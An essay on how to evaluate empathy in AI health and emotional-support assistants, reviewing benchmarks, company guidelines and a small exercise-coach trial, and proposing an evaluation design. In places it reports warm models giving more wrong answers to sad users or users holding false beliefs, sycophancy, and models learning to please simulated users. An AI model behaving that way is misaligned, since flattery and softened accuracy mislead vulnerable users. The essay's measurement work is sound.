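HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of answers about health, consists of 5,000 multi-turn conversations. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading replies, or about ten per conversation. A model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Each conversation has its own rubric, which is an advantage over a checklist of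 phrases.

Emotion is not one of HealthBench's seven themes, which include emergency referrals, uncertainty and adapting an answer to the reader's expertise. For particular conversations, physicians could still have written criteria about a patient's fear. But there are so many other criteria that a model could fail those every time and still get a high overall score.

OpenAI's newer benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, namely consultations about care, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the company released it with a version of ChatGPT for medical professionals. Because the tasks come from clinicians rather than patients, a high score is no evidence about how a model answers a frightened patient.

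Benchmarks for emotional support come closer. *HEART* gives people and models the history of a conversation between someone in distress and a trained peer supporter, asks for the next reply, and has evaluators compare two replies without knowing who wrote them. Twenty of its 300 histories test how a supporter handles hostility that builds gradually or appears suddenly. For the other 280, *HEART* uses moments that had a clear emotional signal and needed no clinical expertise. This selection leaves out the hint about the sister, the question about stage II and the user who wants only facts. Each test also ends after one reply, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model that gives the same response every time.

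*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots over whole conversations. One model plays people seeking help, using 140 starting instructions and 34 personas, and another scores each transcript on 19 measures, including how the chatbot handled a crisis and adapted to the user's culture. When Chacón Sartori ran the same test five times, even the steadiest chatbot's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a different conversation each time at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. If a developer runs the test only once per model, a difference in scores may be due to chance.

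In *AttuneBench* (2026), people talk to a model and annotate each turn, and other models then have to infer what each person felt and which reply they preferred. This avoids relying on onlookers' judgments, and developers can reuse the annotations to test new models. But a model could be good at recognising that someone is frightened and still be poor at replying to them.

### What companies ask of their assistants

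Developers' guidelines state aims, and benchmarks are needed to test whether models meet them. OpenAI states its aims in the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said it could be adapted. This description doesn't specify whether warmth means Reply D or Reply E.

Later changes are more specific. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises matters for disclosures because the warm models in Ibrahim's experiment made more mistakes when a user was sad or held a false belief. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists subjects that need extra care,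 such as self-harm and disordered eating, and quotes the American Psychological Association's advice that young people should balance AI tools with human contact.

Anthropic puts more weight on judgement than on rules. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but argue that they serve people badly in situations the rule-writers didn't foresee. One of their examples is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so isn't in the user's interest might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. If they are right, a rule to express sympathy every time could similarly teach a model that looking kind is what matters.

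The argument is plausible, and it fits the medical students who came to see empathy as a way to earn marks. Following it would make evaluation harder, because a marker can easily check whether a reply recommends a therapist but has to understand the case to judge whether it should have. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use.

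Published tests concentrate on the most serious failures. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports evaluations of sycophancy and of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. Those deserve priority, but an assistant could pass both and still reply to every message about a biopsy, job loss or divorce with the same four sentences.

### A coach with three levels of empathy

None of these tests follows users after the conversation ends. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* followed inactive people for six weeks while a WhatsApp chatbot coached them to exercise more. It compared three versions of the chatbot, all running on GPT-4o. The developers told the non-empathetic version not to express empathy, left the standard version's default style unchanged, and gave the empathetic version an extra module built from Rey Velasco's study of health coaches.

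The module first uses a classifier to produce up to three guesses about the kind of empathic opportunity in the user's message, such as an implied negative feeling or implied self-praise. It then picks one or two response strategies, with probabilities based on how often the coaches used each one for that kind of opportunity. Finally, it adds a description of those strategies to GPT-4o's instructions.

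The classifier made three guesses from nine categories, and the right category was among them 85.3% of the time, which is a lenient test. The ninth category is for messages that fit none of the eight kinds of opportunity. The module assigns a strategy even to these messages, such as repeating the user's words approvingly, so it has no option for messages that need no empathy.

Participants talked to the coach every two days and switched versions each week, so everyone who finished used each version twice. The researchers varied which version came first. Thirty-three people started, and the main analysis covers 13.

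| | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How empathic the chatbot seemed | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Usefulness of its advice (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1–5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in steps per day over a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Participants barely noticed the change in empathy, although Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the non-empathetic version clearly lower scores on all three qualities it rated. One participant said she didn't care whether an exercise coach was empathetic. Another said the empathetic version seemed to be listening, which made him more open to its suggestions. A third liked it in calm weeks but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed.

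The study's best evidence that empathy helped people anyway is that their intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could follow it improved faster with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one. The difference was 0.011 points per day, or nearly half a point over six weeks. But the p-values were 0.031 and 0.047, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing the four outcomes on the check-in form. The empathetic version also had the lowest average on both measures.

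The finding on dropouts is equally fragile. Of the 18 people who dropped out, half (nine) had last talked to the non-empathetic version and 17% (about three) to the empathetic one. If all three versions were equally likely to be the last one used, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Step counts rose significantly during the study, whichever version people were using. Some participants credited the regular check-ins, which made them feel accountable.

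The study is too small to show whether empathy changes behaviour. It is more useful as a model for a larger trial, because it compared what users perceived, what a judge detected and what people did afterwards.

### Designing an evaluation

A developer could begin with sets of four messages that ask the same factual question on its own, with a hint of worry, with a stated fear, and with a request for facts only. All four are necessary because the prompted model in Wang's experiment acknowledged emotion almost every time, with little sign that it could tell when to. The score should therefore be the rate of acknowledgement when a message calls for it minus the rate when it doesn't. An assistant with rates of 90% and 85% would score 5 points, while one with rates of 70% and 10% would score 60.

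The emotional hints in test messages should resemble those in real ones. Shetty's coders found that patients conveyed frustration by typing in capitals or writing "ugh". Labeling is fairly cheap. Randhawa's two annotators earned $360 each for about 1,500 queries, or roughly 50 cents a query for the pair. Because people disagree so often about implied distress, a developer would need more than two readers for each message and a record of how they disagreed.

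Some of the cues should come late in a conversation, where the assistants in Amelung's transcripts tended to miss them. Each scenario also needs several runs because of the variation that Chacón Sartori found. With 100 scenarios, five runs of each and six replies per run, a developer would have 3,000 replies to mark for every version of the model. Simulated users keep this affordable, but models can learn to please them, so real people have to take part in some conversations.

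The people who talk to the assistant about real troubles should rate the replies they receive, because experts' ratings hardly matched recipients' in Kumar's data. Trained observers should read the same conversations, since untrained raters often fail to notice when a reply endorses a one-sided story. People may be too polite in their ratings. One user of the exercise coach hesitated to criticise it in case it got angry. Questions such as "What did it get wrong about your situation?" might draw out more criticism. The coach's developers paid $8 per half-hour in a pilot study, and at that rate half-hour sessions with 500 people would cost $4,000. Each new model would need new conversations because it would write different replies. Asking people to talk about real troubles also requires consent, privacy and someone to step in if a conversation goes badly.

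To find stock phrases, a developer has to compare replies to different people, but the novelty reward that Zhan and colleagues used compares replies only within a conversation. A developer could instead show a reader only the sympathetic sentence from a reply, along with four users' messages, and ask which message it answers. Readers could match "That's a lot to know while the kids don't" almost every time. With "I'm so sorry you're going through this", they would be right about 25% of the time, by chance. The test is easy to run, but replies could pass it by forcing in trivial details. It also doesn't measure how much repetition bothers someone who uses the assistant every week, which would take a panel of regular users.

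Accuracy needs a separate test because the warm models' extra errors barely showed up on standard knowledge tests. The developer can ask each question with and without an expression of sadness, and with and without a mistaken belief, then compare the errors. If a model gets 10% of plain questions wrong, detecting a rise to 14.5% takes about 830 questions in each version, though usually fewer if both versions use the same questions. A computer can mark questions that have a fixed answer, but clinicians would have to mark harder ones, such as whether a reply about stage II is more hopeful than the facts allow. The test should include some users who deserve reassurance, since the models in *FIGS* often withheld it when told to put accuracy first.

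Later outcomes are the most expensive part to measure, but they could expose another update like GPT-4o's. A developer could randomly assign consenting users to one of two finished versions and ask them a week or more later about their distress, what they did about the problem, and how much they were relying on the assistant. Detecting a small effect would require 1,570 people per group at the end. If the study lost the same share of participants as the exercise study, the developer would need to recruit about 4,000 per group. Paying each participant that study's full $60 would cost up to $480,000.

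Such a trial is feasible for a major release but not for every update. Distress can also rise for good reasons, so the results would need careful interpretation. For example, a week after asking about stage II, the woman might be sadder because she has told her children.
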